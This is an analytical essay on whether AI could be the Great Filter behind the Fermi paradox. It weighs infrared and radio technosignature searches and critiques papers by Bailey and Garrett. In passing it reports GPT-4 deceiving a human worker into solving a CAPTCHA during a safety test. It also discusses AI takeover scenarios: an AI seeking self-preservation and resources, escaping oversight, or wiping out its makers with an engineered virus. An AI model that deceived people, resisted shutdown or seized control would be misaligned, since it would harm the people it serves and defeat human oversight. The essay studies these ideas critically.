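Project Hephaistos, a search based at Uppsala University, examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. In 2024 the team reported seven candidates, all of them small, cool stars known as M dwarfs. Their infrared light matched what swarms of artificial structures would emit at about 100 to 275 kelvins if they captured 7–17% of the starlight.

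At least two of the seven candidates were false alarms. Part IV of *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports James Webb Space Telescope observations of candidates D and E. In each case, the infrared light came from a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from the star on the sky. WISE had blended the two because its images are blurred over 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometers and 12 arcseconds at 22. A real swarm would have been less than 0.01 arcseconds across, far too small for Webb to resolve.

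The team had underestimated how often a suitable background galaxy would lie close enough to a star by coincidence. It calculated the chance for a given star as about 1 in 80,000, but applied it only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences. Some of those stars were in that group only because a background galaxy had made them appear bright enough. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 coincidences, although other checks would have removed many of them.

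The remaining five candidates are unresolved but look doubtful. Several of the original seven lie close to radio emission, which is rare for M dwarfs but common for active galaxies. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) adds that the infrared source is slightly offset from the visible star for most of them. In part III of *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found that the stars appear to be normal M dwarfs. Those with spectra show no sign of being young enough to explain a thick disk of dust. The infrared excess still has no clear explanation, but Webb could test the remaining five in the same way.

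The sample is only about 0.005% of the stars in the Galaxy. Even if all seven candidates are natural, the whole Galaxy could still contain up to about 60,000 Dyson spheres, at 95% confidence. This limit assumes that the sample is typical and that the search would have caught every Dyson sphere in it.

### Radio searches

Croft (2026) set the newest radio limits in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*. He searched a 2 to 4 gigahertz survey of most of the sky for unexplained emission from stars within about 330 light years. In the survey's first catalog, 51 radio sources closely matched the position of a star. Fifty were known natural emitters, and the other turned out not to be at the star.

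For a typical star, Croft could rule out steady emission above 4 × 10⁸ watts per hertz. Earth's combined radio leakage is about 400 watts per hertz, a million times weaker, so the search would have missed a copy of present-day Earth around any of the 210,191 stars.

Most radio searches look instead for signals confined to a very narrow range of frequencies, which no known natural source produces. The largest of these searches is Breakthrough Listen, a $100 million program that began in 2015. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) describes two of the program's main surveys, which together covered 1,327 stars at 1.1 to 3.45 gigahertz in about 1,445 hours, or roughly one hour per star. According to Croft, the larger survey could have detected any transmitter that appeared as strong as one sending 10¹³ watts equally in all directions.

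The best-known candidate signal, BLC1, came from observations of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. It passed every test the program had at the time. The team then found similar signals when the telescope pointed elsewhere, and concluded that the source was human technology.

Since 2022 Breakthrough Listen has also used data from MeerKAT, an array of 64 dishes in South Africa. Other astronomers choose where the array points. The search covers about 29,000 new stars a month from a list of 32 million, so completing the list would take about 90 years. Each observation lasts 290 seconds. If a transmitter's beam swept past Earth for five minutes once a day, one observation would have less than a 1% chance of catching it.

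Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, similarly argues that large radio telescopes observe only a tiny part of the sky at a time, so they would probably miss alien civilizations if the Galaxy had only a handful.

A radio search succeeds only if somebody transmits strongly enough, toward Earth, at the right frequency and at the right time. Finding no radio signals is therefore weak evidence against a surviving AI, which might have no reason to transmit and which Garrett, in his later papers, expects to become undetectable. Machines give off waste heat in all directions for as long as they run, whether or not anyone intends it, so the failure to find any is strong evidence, but only against an AI that uses energy on an enormous scale.

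### Artifacts in the Solar System

A probe near Earth would be evidence of expansion even if its builders used very little energy. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) counts the lack of known artifacts as evidence that no old machine civilization arose within reach of the Sun. The strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search has been. The paper's estimates assume probes of about 10 kilograms, and nobody has searched most of the Solar System for objects that small.

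The Moon is among the best-mapped places to look for alien probes. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed most of it at about a meter per pixel, so a 10-kilogram probe might fill a single pixel. Spacecraft have visited only about 20 of the more than one million known asteroids. From Earth, a one-meter-wide probe would appear a million times fainter than an equally reflective one-kilometer-wide asteroid at the same distance.

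MacMahon and Czech mention that astronomers have also used the Allen Telescope Array in California to observe 3I/ATLAS, a comet from outside the Solar System. Such radio observations could reveal an active transmitter but not a dormant probe.

### What is excluded, constrained and untested

| Possibility | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies that turn more than 85% of their starlight into mid-infrared waste heat | Excluded in the sample | None among about 100,000 galaxies (Griffith and colleagues) |
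| Galaxies completely enclosed and barely warmer than the microwave background | Excluded in the sample | None among about three million galaxies (Lacki) |
| Galaxies that capture about a fifth of their starlight | Constrained | At most 1 in 6,200 ordinary-looking galaxies (Huang and colleagues) |
| Galaxies that capture about 5% of their starlight | Constrained | At most 14.6% of galaxies (Curtis and colleagues) |
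| Single engineered stars | Constrained | No confirmed case among five million nearby stars; five doubtful candidates remain |
| Civilizations with radio leakage like Earth's | Untested beyond the Solar System | A million times too faint for the newest survey (Croft) |
| Machines at every star that use little energy | Untested in other galaxies | Far below every waste-heat limit |
| Small dormant probes in the Solar System | Almost untested | No search at the necessary resolution beyond a few bodies |

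## Mark Bailey's 2023 paper: AI as a rival species and as a hunter of civilizations

*Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) addresses intelligence professionals. Mark Bailey, who chairs the Cyber Intelligence and Data Science Department at the US National Intelligence University, reaches AI mostly by elimination, setting aside natural disasters, a rare origin of life, climate change and nuclear war. Near the end he adds a different idea, that the filter may be an alien AI that travels through space and destroys civilizations that reveal themselves. Astronomers have found no galaxy full of machines that use huge amounts of energy, but they have hardly begun to look for small, quiet ones, and both facts bear on his argument.

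### Why survivors underestimate catastrophes

Nobody can find traces of a catastrophe that would have prevented their own existence, so past disasters look rarer than they were. To show this, Bailey borrows a model from Ćirković. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happens, and Q the probability that humans exist anyway if it does. Without a catastrophe, humans are certain to exist. The probability that the catastrophe happened, given that humans exist, is then

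PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This probability is never larger than P. For example, if a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening and humans had a 1% chance of surviving it, people looking back would estimate only about a 1% chance that it had happened.

Bailey then applies the Doomsday argument, which he credits to the philosopher John Leslie, to humanity's future. In this argument, everyone who will ever live is numbered in order of birth, and you are at about number 60 billion. Humanity either dies out after 100 billion people or spreads into space and reaches 10¹⁸. If the two futures seemed equally likely at first, your early position strongly favors the short one. Bailey puts the remaining chance of expansion at about 0.001.

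That figure contains an error, because Bailey names 10¹⁸ future humans but computes with 10¹⁴. With 10¹⁸, the chance of expansion falls to about one in 10 million, which would support his conclusion more strongly. The larger problem is that the argument treats you as a random draw from some group of observers, and philosophers dispute who belongs in the group. Bailey acknowledges this and replies that Bostrom's version, which draws from moments of experience instead of whole lives, can reduce the difficulty. But that version still needs a group to draw from. If the group includes machine minds, the same calculation counts against a future in which an AI fills the Galaxy with them. The argument also gives no indication of what the doom would be.

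### Eliminating the other candidates

Bailey first sets aside natural disasters as candidates for the Great Filter, but one of his reasons supports the opposite conclusion. He argues that sterilizing impacts are more probable than the record suggests, and concludes that they are less likely to be the filter. But if they are more common, they should end life on more planets.

Bailey's other reason, a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, is better. The study put the annual chance of human extinction from all natural causes below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. At the second figure, a civilization that needed 1,000 years to settle other worlds would face a natural risk of about 1%, far too little for a late filter. The study's limit does not apply to the billions of years before such a civilization appears, and Bailey concedes in a footnote that violent events were more frequent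 in the early Solar System. Wilman and colleagues consider gamma-ray bursts, stellar explosions that can be lethal across thousands of light years, a more promising natural filter than asteroids. They report an estimate that catastrophic bursts struck Earth about once per billion years when it formed, five times the present rate.

Bailey rules out climate change as the Great Filter because it is slow. He thinks the filter must strike too fast for an intelligent species to respond, although he adds that humanity may fail to use the time it has. A slow threat could still be the filter if nearly every civilization failed in that way.

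Bailey sets nuclear war aside on the grounds that deterrence works, the weapons are hard to build, and "we've already survived" the threat. This overlooks his own point about observation bias. Even if nuclear war destroyed 99 of every 100 civilizations, the remaining one could still say it had survived. The weapons also still exist, so humanity has survived at most the first eighty years of the risk.

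AI is then the remaining candidate, but only because Bailey considers few others. He leaves out engineered pathogens, which Sotos had modeled as a Great Filter five years earlier.

### What one inhabited planet can show

Bailey's process of elimination depends most on biology, because if life or intelligence almost never arises, there is little left for AI to explain. He rejects the idea that life rarely arises, mainly because it violates the Copernican principle, which he takes to mean that Earth is representative of Earth-like planets. He adds that thermodynamics favors living systems, that organisms on Earth survive in extreme environments, and that the Kepler space telescope has found many Earth-like planets.

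Earth cannot be a representative sample of how often life arises, because observers can find themselves only on a planet where it did. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, explain the problem with an urn of red and white balls. If you draw one ball at random and it is white, you can reasonably guess that white balls are common. But if you sleep through the draws and someone wakes you only when the first white ball appears, you will see a white ball whether the urn holds millions of them or one. A bigger urn does not make white balls more common, and for the same reason the many planets Kepler found do not show that life is common.

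Balbi and Lingam then calculate how much the existence of life on Earth reveals. If each of N habitable planets in the Galaxy has a probability p of producing life, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

They combine this with three different initial assumptions about p. The table gives the value that p exceeds with 95% confidence in each case.

| Initial assumption about p | Before counting Earth | If N is 10 | If N is 10 million |
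|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: all values equally likely | 0.049 | 0.11 | 0.049 |
| Neutral: all orders of magnitude equally likely | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.015 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pessimistic: very small values favored | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Optimists and pessimists barely change their views. Under the neutral assumption, Earth provides some evidence about how improbable life can be, but the limit it sets weakens as the number of habitable planets grows. If there are ten such planets, life must be fairly probable for even one to have it, whereas among 10 million, life could be very improbable and still arise on one.

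Some researchers defend using Earth to draw conclusions about life on other planets. According to *Terrestrial Life in Light of the Copernican Principle* (2024), Earth's history would be a meaningful guide if most life elsewhere also began in forms like bacteria. Biologists could then infer what alien life is like, but not how often it starts, and according to the paper, even a second inhabited planet would not settle whether Earth is privileged. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) describes a weaker Copernican principle, under which intelligence evolves in distant places independently of its evolution here. That principle holds even if the chance of life around a given star is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so it is compatible with humanity being alone.

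Bailey tries to avoid the difficulty by restating the filter. Hanson describes it as a step that rarely succeeds, while Bailey describes it as an event that usually prevents intelligent life. Bailey calls the two versions logically equivalent but claims that only Hanson's makes Earth an outlier. If they are equivalent, both must make Earth an outlier. A planet that escapes an event that nearly always happens is just as exceptional as one that passes a nearly impossible step.

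His elimination also omits the later biological steps. He doesn't discuss the origin of complex cells, which Wilman and colleagues note is the early filter researchers propose most often.

### AI as a second intelligent species

Bailey's case for AI as the Great Filter starts with the systems of 2022 and 2023. He describes Loab, the nickname for a disturbing woman whom an image generator produced from prompts with no obvious connection to her. He also cites a safety test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software, by pretending to have impaired vision. He uses both examples to argue that an AI can behave in ways its designers neither intended nor understand. Bailey expects more capable systems to develop their own goals, which might differ from those their designers chose.

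He then uses what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls the second species argument, that an advanced AI would be like another intelligent species on the same planet. The last time two such species met, modern humans interbred with the Neanderthals, killed them and possibly ate them. Bailey suspects that a planet has room for only one most intelligent species.

The comparison gives some reason to fear displacement, but it is a poor model of the Great Filter. Modern humans outlasted the Neanderthals and then settled almost the entire planet. If AI is to humans as modern humans were to Neanderthals, we should expect AI to spread too.

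Bailey uses two ideas from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) to answer the hope that an AI would be friendly or would have no drive to expand. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine's only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi, so intelligence alone would not lead an AI to value human life.

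The thesis removes one reason for optimism, but it also makes it harder to argue that AI is the Great Filter. Bostrom presents it as a claim about which combinations are possible, not how often each would occur. If goals vary that freely, AIs built by billions of different species should have many different goals. Some might protect their makers, and others might try to fill their galaxies with machines. AI can be a late filter only if practically all of them cause their makers' deaths and do not visibly expand.

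### Why shared sub-goals lead to expansion

The second idea is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals because these are useful for almost any final goal. Bailey lists self-preservation, resources and power, better technology, and self-improvement. He points out that many of these goals are zero-sum, so humans and an AI could come into conflict over them even if the AI was not hostile to humans. Bostrom writes in a note that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

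The same reasoning gives an AI grounds to expand beyond its home planet. In Bostrom's account, an AI that can build one self-replicating probe need only launch it to reach much of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defenses and computers for it. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count. Each check would be worth less to the AI than the one before, but it would continue if nothing else were worth more.

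This is a serious problem for Bailey's main proposal, which requires an AI that wants resources enough to take them from its makers despite their resistance. Such an AI would have at least as much reason to take the asteroids and planets of uninhabited systems, where nobody would resist. Bailey himself says that a competitive alien AI might look for resources elsewhere, including on Earth. His argument therefore supports one premise of the visibility objection, that some surviving AIs expand. The infrared surveys then count against his proposal, because an AI that kept acquiring energy would eventually produce the waste heat that they failed to find.

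He could try to weaken the premise. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that instrumental convergence is much less general than Bostrom suggests. Something may be useful without being worth what it takes to get it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one. Likewise, an AI that wanted only to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by stopping to hoard resources.

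Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices would be rational for it. He finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve the AI's present desires, or give it more options later. He finds no general bias toward survival or acquiring resources. If he is right, a superintelligence is less likely to expand but also less likely to destroy its makers, and Bailey's argument holds only if AI destroys its makers in almost every civilization.

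A narrower defense is that an AI might kill its makers to avoid being switched off, without wanting resources, and then have no use for anything more. However, an AI that wanted to be safe would also have reason to keep copies of itself around other stars and watch for rival AIs there. Bostrom does list reasons why an AI might leave a technology undeveloped, such as a final value that forbids it or a fear that the technology would become dangerous if the AI's own control broke down. Any of these might keep one AI from spreading to other stars, but Bailey's argument requires them to stop nearly every AI.

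### The hunter and the deadly probes hypothesis

Bailey closes by suggesting that a civilization could be destroyed without ever building AI. In this scenario, an alien species built a competitive AI first, and that AI now moves through space, eliminating biological rivals that reveal themselves. He warns that signaling our presence may therefore be unwise. His main recommendation, a global moratorium on some kinds of AI research, would not protect against such an AI.

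The suggestion has a clear advantage over the rest of the paper because it allows for AIs that expand, as long as their expansion isn't visible. It also requires only one AI with unusual habits, while Bailey's main proposal requires the same outcome in billions of separate cases.

But Bailey's proposed motive, the search for resources, does not explain why an AI would wait for a signal. The Sun and its planets were available for billions of years before anyone on Earth built a radio. A signal reveals a possible competitor, so the hunters must want to prevent rivals while leaving nearly all the matter around them unused.

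Brin had discussed this scenario forty years earlier as the "deadly probes" hypothesis. *Xenology*, a popular version of his 1983 review, traces it to two science fiction writers. In Fred Saberhagen's stories, a civilization lets loose killing machines called Berserkers. In Gregory Benford's variant, a paranoid species deliberately sends out self-replicating probes, which fill the Galaxy, home in on new radio traffic and bomb its source. Brin remarks that it is already too late to recall broadcasts such as the American television comedy *I Love Lucy*, which are still spreading through space.

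In the review, Brin concluded that only deadly probes and "ecological holocaust", in which waves of settlers ruin the worlds they occupy, were wholly consistent with both observation and what he called non-exclusivity. This is the principle that species will behave in different ways unless something forces them to conform, as deadly probes would.

Wilman and colleagues summarize Ćirković's 2018 review of the hypothesis. In his account, malignant and probably stealthy self-replicating probes dominate whole galaxies and destroy new civilizations early, either by design or by accident, so Earth's destruction is only a matter of time. Unless someone enforces a universal ban on building them, the probes could infect the Galaxy forever and develop complex ecosystems of their own. Ćirković noted that the scenario fits all the evidence and has received remarkably little attention since Brin. *Hunters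 in the dark*, a 2013 conference poster by Sandberg and Armstrong, is one exception and applied game theory to the scenario.

The hypothesis that machines are hiding fits all the evidence, but this is only weak support, because hidden machines would leave little to observe. An empty Galaxy fits the same evidence with far fewer assumptions.

### What the hunters would have to do

The hunters must first cover the Galaxy, and they have had enough time. At a tenth of the speed of light, probes could spread throughout it in as little as 650,000 years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). It is less clear that the probes could keep working. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that copying errors accumulate over generations until the probes break down, which would limit each civilization's probes to a small sphere. *Technosignatures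 of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) disputes this, arguing that designers could keep the copying accurate and that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail.

If the copying works, the probes must also limit their own numbers. Ivliev cites a warning by Carl Sagan and William Newman that unrestrained probes could become a dangerous infection of the Galaxy, which might lead advanced civilizations to avoid building them. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* discusses an estimate that such probes would consume the Galaxy within 150 generations and number about 10⁴⁷. The hunters' limit must survive every copying, perhaps for billions of years, because a single line of probes that lost it could multiply until it became visible.

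Other probes might hunt down any that broke the rule, but they seem unlikely to keep the Galaxy looking empty. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, modeled probes that mutate and begin to prey on one another as they move between stars. In many of the stable outcomes, large numbers of prey survived. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) also concluded that predators cannot resolve the Fermi paradox.

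Earth's survival further limits where the hunters can be. *I Love Lucy* first aired in 1951, so its earliest broadcasts have traveled for about 75 years. A hunter in the Solar System could have picked them up within hours. For a hunter at another star, the broadcasts would take one year per light year to reach it, and the trip here at a tenth of light speed would take another ten years per light year. Only hunters within about 7 light years could have arrived by now.

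The hunters also cannot be much farther away if they are to stop civilizations in time. If a civilization needs 200 years after its first broadcasts to launch its own AI toward other stars, hunters travelling at a tenth of light speed must start from within about 18 light years. Keeping every star in the Galaxy that close to a base would take roughly 500 million bases, or one for every 200 stars. Even that many bases could be very hard to see if each used only as much power as humanity does. Faster hunters could use fewer bases, spaced farther apart. At any speed, hunters would need far better receivers than human astronomers have, since the newest radio survey could not have detected radio leakage like Earth's from another star.

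It is also unclear why the hunters would wait for radio signals. Wilman and colleagues date the first buildup of oxygen in Earth's atmosphere to about 2.4 billion years ago, and a distant telescope could in principle have detected it as a possible sign of life. Destroying microbes would be easier and safer than fighting a technological species. Perhaps the hunters respond only to technology, or reached this part of the Galaxy recently. Observation bias also weakens the objection, because nobody could raise it on a planet the hunters had sterilized.

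The hunter hypothesis has more trouble explaining other galaxies. Infrared surveys have found no sign of galaxy-wide engineering, and if hunters are the reason, they must have suppressed every large expansion in those galaxies too. Probes traveling at a tenth of light speed would need 2.7 billion years to reach a galaxy 270 million light years away. Either the hunters set out very early and crossed the space between galaxies, or separate groups of them arose many times and all stayed hidden.

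## Michael Garrett's 2024 paper: AI ends civilizations within 200 years

In a five-page paper in the June 2024 volume of *Acta Astronautica*, Michael Garrett proposes that each civilization's own AI destroys it, because AI improves much faster than the technology for living on other planets. His proposal doesn't require alien hunters. Garrett directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics at the University of Manchester. He cites Bailey's paper as an earlier proposal of the same kind, and adds an estimate of how long civilizations last and, from that, how many the Galaxy should hold.

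### Two ways for AI to end a civilization

Garrett assumes that other technical civilizations arise in the Milky Way, and that each develops AI and then artificial superintelligence (ASI), which surpasses its makers in nearly every field. The first danger comes before ASI, when competing groups put AI into their weapons. AI makes decisions so quickly that a conflict can grow far beyond what anyone intended. His example is a global thermonuclear war that starts when nations rely on AI for real-time defense decisions, and that would destroy both the civilization and its machines. In an article for The Conversation, he describes the same danger as nations giving more and more power to competing autonomous systems.

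The second danger Garrett describes is an ASI that soon outgrows any oversight and no longer needs its makers. Living things use energy and space, so an ASI concerned with efficient computation might regard them as a nuisance. It could eliminate them quickly, for instance by releasing an engineered virus.

Garrett also asks whether a civilization could save itself by merging with its AI through brain-computer interfaces. He thinks this is unlikely, because AI would gain little from a partner that needs complicated upkeep, has limited processing power and declines quickly. That might lead a finished ASI to refuse a merger, but the civilization might choose to start merging decades earlier. There might then be no separate biological species left for an ASI to eliminate. Garrett gives no reason why such a hybrid civilization could not last and be detected.

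### The race between AI and space settlement

Both dangers are greatest while everyone lives on one planet. Garrett argues that if a species had settled several planets, a disaster on one would leave the populations on the others alive and able to learn from it. Remote outposts could also serve as test sites for advanced AI.

Garrett expects almost no civilization to establish a self-sustaining settlement in space before it develops artificial superintelligence (ASI). AI development is mainly a problem of computation and information, and it speeds up as data and processing power grow. Space settlement is held back by energy limits, the strength of materials, a hostile environment and unsolved medical problems. He expects humans to develop ASI within a few decades but a self-sustaining settlement only after many decades and possibly centuries, and he thinks other civilizations will face the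 same gap.

In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a one-in-three chance that, on the current trajectory, superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). SpaceX's Starship rocket has reached orbit but still has major capabilities to demonstrate (Jones, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, 2026). Elon Musk expects a city on the Moon to take perhaps less than 10 years and one on Mars more than 20 (Kommersant, *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет*, 2026).

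However, Garrett notes the irony that AI will probably be a key tool for the breakthroughs that space settlement requires. If a civilization has useful AI for a few decades before it has ASI, settlement might come much sooner than its earlier progress in space would suggest.

### From a short lifetime to one or two civilizations

If AI must destroy a civilization before it settles other planets, the civilization is detectable for at most the time between its first radio transmissions and its first lasting settlements. Garrett estimates this time at 100 to 200 years and uses it as L in the Drake equation. In The Conversation he gives a figure below 100 years, counting from 1960, when humanity could first exchange signals with other stars, to 2040, his estimate for ASI. Both estimates come from the history of a single civilization that has not ended. His value for L is therefore an assumption,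 and the small number of civilizations he calculates follows from it.

To get that number, he also needs the other six factors of the Drake equation. For the product of the first three, which are astronomical, he uses 0.1, a value from Prantzos's 2020 paper *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*. Prantzos starts with 8 new stars a year, the Galaxy's average over its history. About 10% have a suitable mass, so they live long enough for intelligence to evolve and are bright enough to warm a planet that doesn't orbit so close that one side always faces the star. About 20% of those have a planet of roughly Earth's size in a roughly Earth-like orbit. The product is 0.16, which Prantzos rounds to 0.1 habitable planets a year. He leaves out red dwarfs, the most common stars. Including them would multiply the number of planets by 10 to 20.

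For the three biological factors Garrett also uses a product of 0.1, so one habitable planet in ten eventually produces a technical civilization. He calls such values highly optimistic and acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. The equation then becomes

N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

One new civilization appears every century. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, the Galaxy holds one or two at a time, including humanity.

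In *SETI reloaded, Next Generation Radio Telescopes, Transients and Cognitive Computing* (2015), Garrett used N = L, which assumes the Green Bank rate of one new civilization a year. At that rate, the 2024 paper's lifetimes of 100 to 200 years would give 100 to 200 civilizations. His 2024 estimate is 5,000 to 10,000 times lower than Drake's 10,000. The shorter L accounts for a factor of 50 to 100, and the lower rate at which civilizations form, which has nothing to do with AI, accounts for a factor of 100.

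The 80-year lifetime in the popular article gives N = 0.8. Prantzos explains that a value below one can be read as the fraction of time during which the Galaxy contains a civilization. He describes such civilizations as alone in space but not in time, because others came before them and more will follow. At one new civilization per century, humanity would have had about a million predecessors in the last 100 million years.

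### Why radio silence hardly tests the estimate

Garrett says that a short L is consistent with the failure of radio searches, but so are much longer lifetimes. If L were 10,000 years, his equation would give 100 civilizations. Placed at random in a disk 100,000 light years across, each would typically be more than 4,000 light years from its nearest neighbor. Prantzos uses a formula that divides a somewhat smaller disk equally among the civilizations, which would put them 8,000 light years apart.

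Croft's 2026 radio survey covered 210,191 stars, all within about 330 light years. The table shows the probability that the survey included at least one civilization, for different values of L. The probabilities are based on Garrett's birth rate and the assumption that civilizations are spread evenly among the Galaxy's 100 billion stars.

| L | Civilizations now | Chance that the survey included one |
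|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 2 | 1 in 240,000 |
| 10,000 years | 100 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 1 million years | 10,000 | 1 in 48 |
| 100 million years | 1 million | 88% |

These are the chances that a civilization was in the sample. To be detected, it would also have needed a transmitter about a million times as strong as Earth's combined radio leakage. Even Breakthrough Listen's list of 32 million stars would have a 3% chance of including any of 100 civilizations.

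*The contact frontier in Galactic civilization networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It counts two civilizations as possible partners if a signal from one could reach the other within a communicative lifetime (L). With 0.015 new civilizations a year, close to Garrett's rate, a civilization at the Sun's distance from the center of the Galaxy can expect one partner only if L is about 6,100 years, which would mean 91 civilizations in the Galaxy.

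The expected number of partners grows with the cube of L, because the number of civilizations grows with L and the area their signals can cross grows with L squared. At Garrett's rate, the expected number reaches one when L is about 7,000 years. When L is 200 years, it is about 1/43,000. Silence is therefore the normal result for any lifetime from a century to several thousand years, and it cannot show that civilizations die soon after they invent AI.

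More thorough searches close to Earth may not help much. Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, asked how many alien signals would have to have reached Earth unnoticed in the past 65 years for signals from within a few hundred light years to be readily detectable today. The answer was implausibly large, and could exceed the number of habitable planets in that region.

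### What becomes of the machines

The visibility objection concerns the ASI that outlives its makers, and Garrett's account of machine civilizations strengthens the objection. He calls a post-biological civilization, one made up of machines, especially well adapted to space exploration, and says it could spread throughout the Galaxy despite long travel times and a harsh environment. He mentions Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send very light electronic probes to Proxima Centauri, and thinks the first successful attempt might come before 2100. That date is 140 years after 1960, within the 100 to 200 years he gives a civilization. Such a probe could not copy itself or settle anything, but on his timetable a civilization may send probes to other stars before it ends.

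Astronomers have found no Type II or Type III civilizations, which use the energy of a whole star or galaxy. Garrett concludes that they are very rare or do not exist, and takes this as further support for a filter that stops civilizations within a few centuries.

The absence of such civilizations supports the existence of some filter, as Hanson argued, but not Garrett's in particular, because one of his two routes produces the kind of machine civilization that he says could spread through the Galaxy. If many ASIs had killed their makers and survived, the searches he cites should have had a better chance of finding something. The failure of those searches supports his proposal only if the ASIs die as well.

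Garrett's conclusion describes calamities that bring about the "demise of both a biological and post-biological technical civilisation". But only the war scenario explains why the machines would be destroyed too. Nuclear weapons destroy computers, factories and power stations as well as cities. An engineered virus would not harm computers, and an ASI that used one would presumably have first made sure it could run the power stations without people.

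An AI might mistakenly kill its makers while it still needed them to repair its hardware, and it would then soon fail too. This would give Garrett a useful second mechanism, which would apply to any civilization whose AI became dangerous before its robots could do the repairs. However, he rules it out because, although he thinks AI may need biological support, he finds it hard to imagine that ASI would.

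The war route has the opposite weakness, because it explains why the machines would disappear but not why all of their makers would. A nuclear war could leave survivors in remote places. They might need thousands of years to rebuild, but Bostrom ruled out temporary collapses because such delays are trivial on the timescale of the Galaxy. The survivors would then face the same dangers again, and for war to be the Great Filter, they would have to fail every time. An ASI with a virus could kill the whole species, but it would still control the planet afterward, so neither route reliably removes both the machines and their makers.

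Rival ASIs might destroy one another in a war, which would fit the description in The Conversation of autonomous systems fighting for competing nations. But wars between humans usually leave a winner, and Garrett gives no reason why wars between ASIs would almost never leave one.

### What his own figures require

Garrett's model implies that many civilizations have existed, although few exist now. At 0.01 new civilizations a year, a Galaxy 10 billion years old has produced about 100 million. If the first ones took several billion years to evolve, as humanity did, the total would be smaller, but the last 5 billion years alone would still give 50 million. Nearly all of them arose long enough ago for their machines to have crossed the Galaxy. Even if a crossing takes 20 million years, only about 200,000 civilizations are too recent.

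If one in a million of those 100 million civilizations had left an AI that lasted and became visible, there would be about 100 such AIs. The expected number falls below one only if the fraction is less than one in 100 million. Garrett writes that "almost all" technical civilizations collapse, a phrase most readers would accept for 99% or 99.9%. At 99.9%, 100,000 civilizations would remain, and they could settle the Galaxy.

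The infrared surveys set a stricter limit on the most conspicuous behavior, which is capturing nearly all the starlight in a galaxy. At Garrett's rate, and with one ASI per civilization, the 100,000 galaxies that Griffith and colleagues searched would have produced 10 trillion ASIs. The chance that a given ASI captures nearly all of its galaxy's starlight must then be below about 3 in 10 trillion.

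The proposal also requires the gap between ASI and space settlement to vary little from one civilization to another. Suppose settlement comes 100 years after ASI on average, and the gap follows a bell curve. For settlement to come first in fewer than one case in 100 million, the average gap must be at least 5.6 standard deviations, so the standard deviation can be no more than about 18 years. That is very little variation for species with different bodies, planets and histories. A species with a second habitable world nearby, or weaker gravity to escape, might settle space generations before it built a powerful computer.

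All of this depends on the optimistic value for biology. Prantzos's figure of 0.1 habitable planets a year amounts to a billion such planets over the Galaxy's history. Let f be the fraction that produce a civilization and s the fraction of civilizations that leave a lasting, visible AI. The expected number of such AIs is then 10⁹ × f × s, and the Great Silence requires roughly

f × s < 10⁻⁹

| Fraction of habitable planets that produce a civilization (f) | Civilizations ever | Largest fraction that may leave a visible AI (s) |
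|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Garrett) | 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | No limit |

In the last row, humanity is probably the only civilization the Galaxy has ever had, and the Galaxy would look the same whether AI is harmless or kills everyone. An f of 10⁻⁹ is far below Garrett's value, but three steps that each succeed one time in a thousand would produce it, and nobody has evidence to rule that out. The silence limits only the product of f and s. Garrett assumes a large f, so s must be almost zero, and he then has to explain why.

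### Whether other planets would be a refuge

Garrett presents settling other planets as the main protection against AI besides regulation. It would help against his first danger, because a self-sufficient colony could survive a nuclear war on the home planet, even one that AI helped start. The colony would also escape a virus, unless someone carried the virus there.

An ASI that wanted the colonists dead could try more than once, and on more than one planet. Garrett himself argues that it would be better suited to space travel than they are. It might not even need a ship, because any colony in regular contact with home would receive its software, and radio signals reach Mars in less than half an hour. A reader made this objection in a comment on Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), predicting that superintelligent AIs would reach a space colony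 before the humans did. The reader added that AI would not be much of a Great Filter otherwise.

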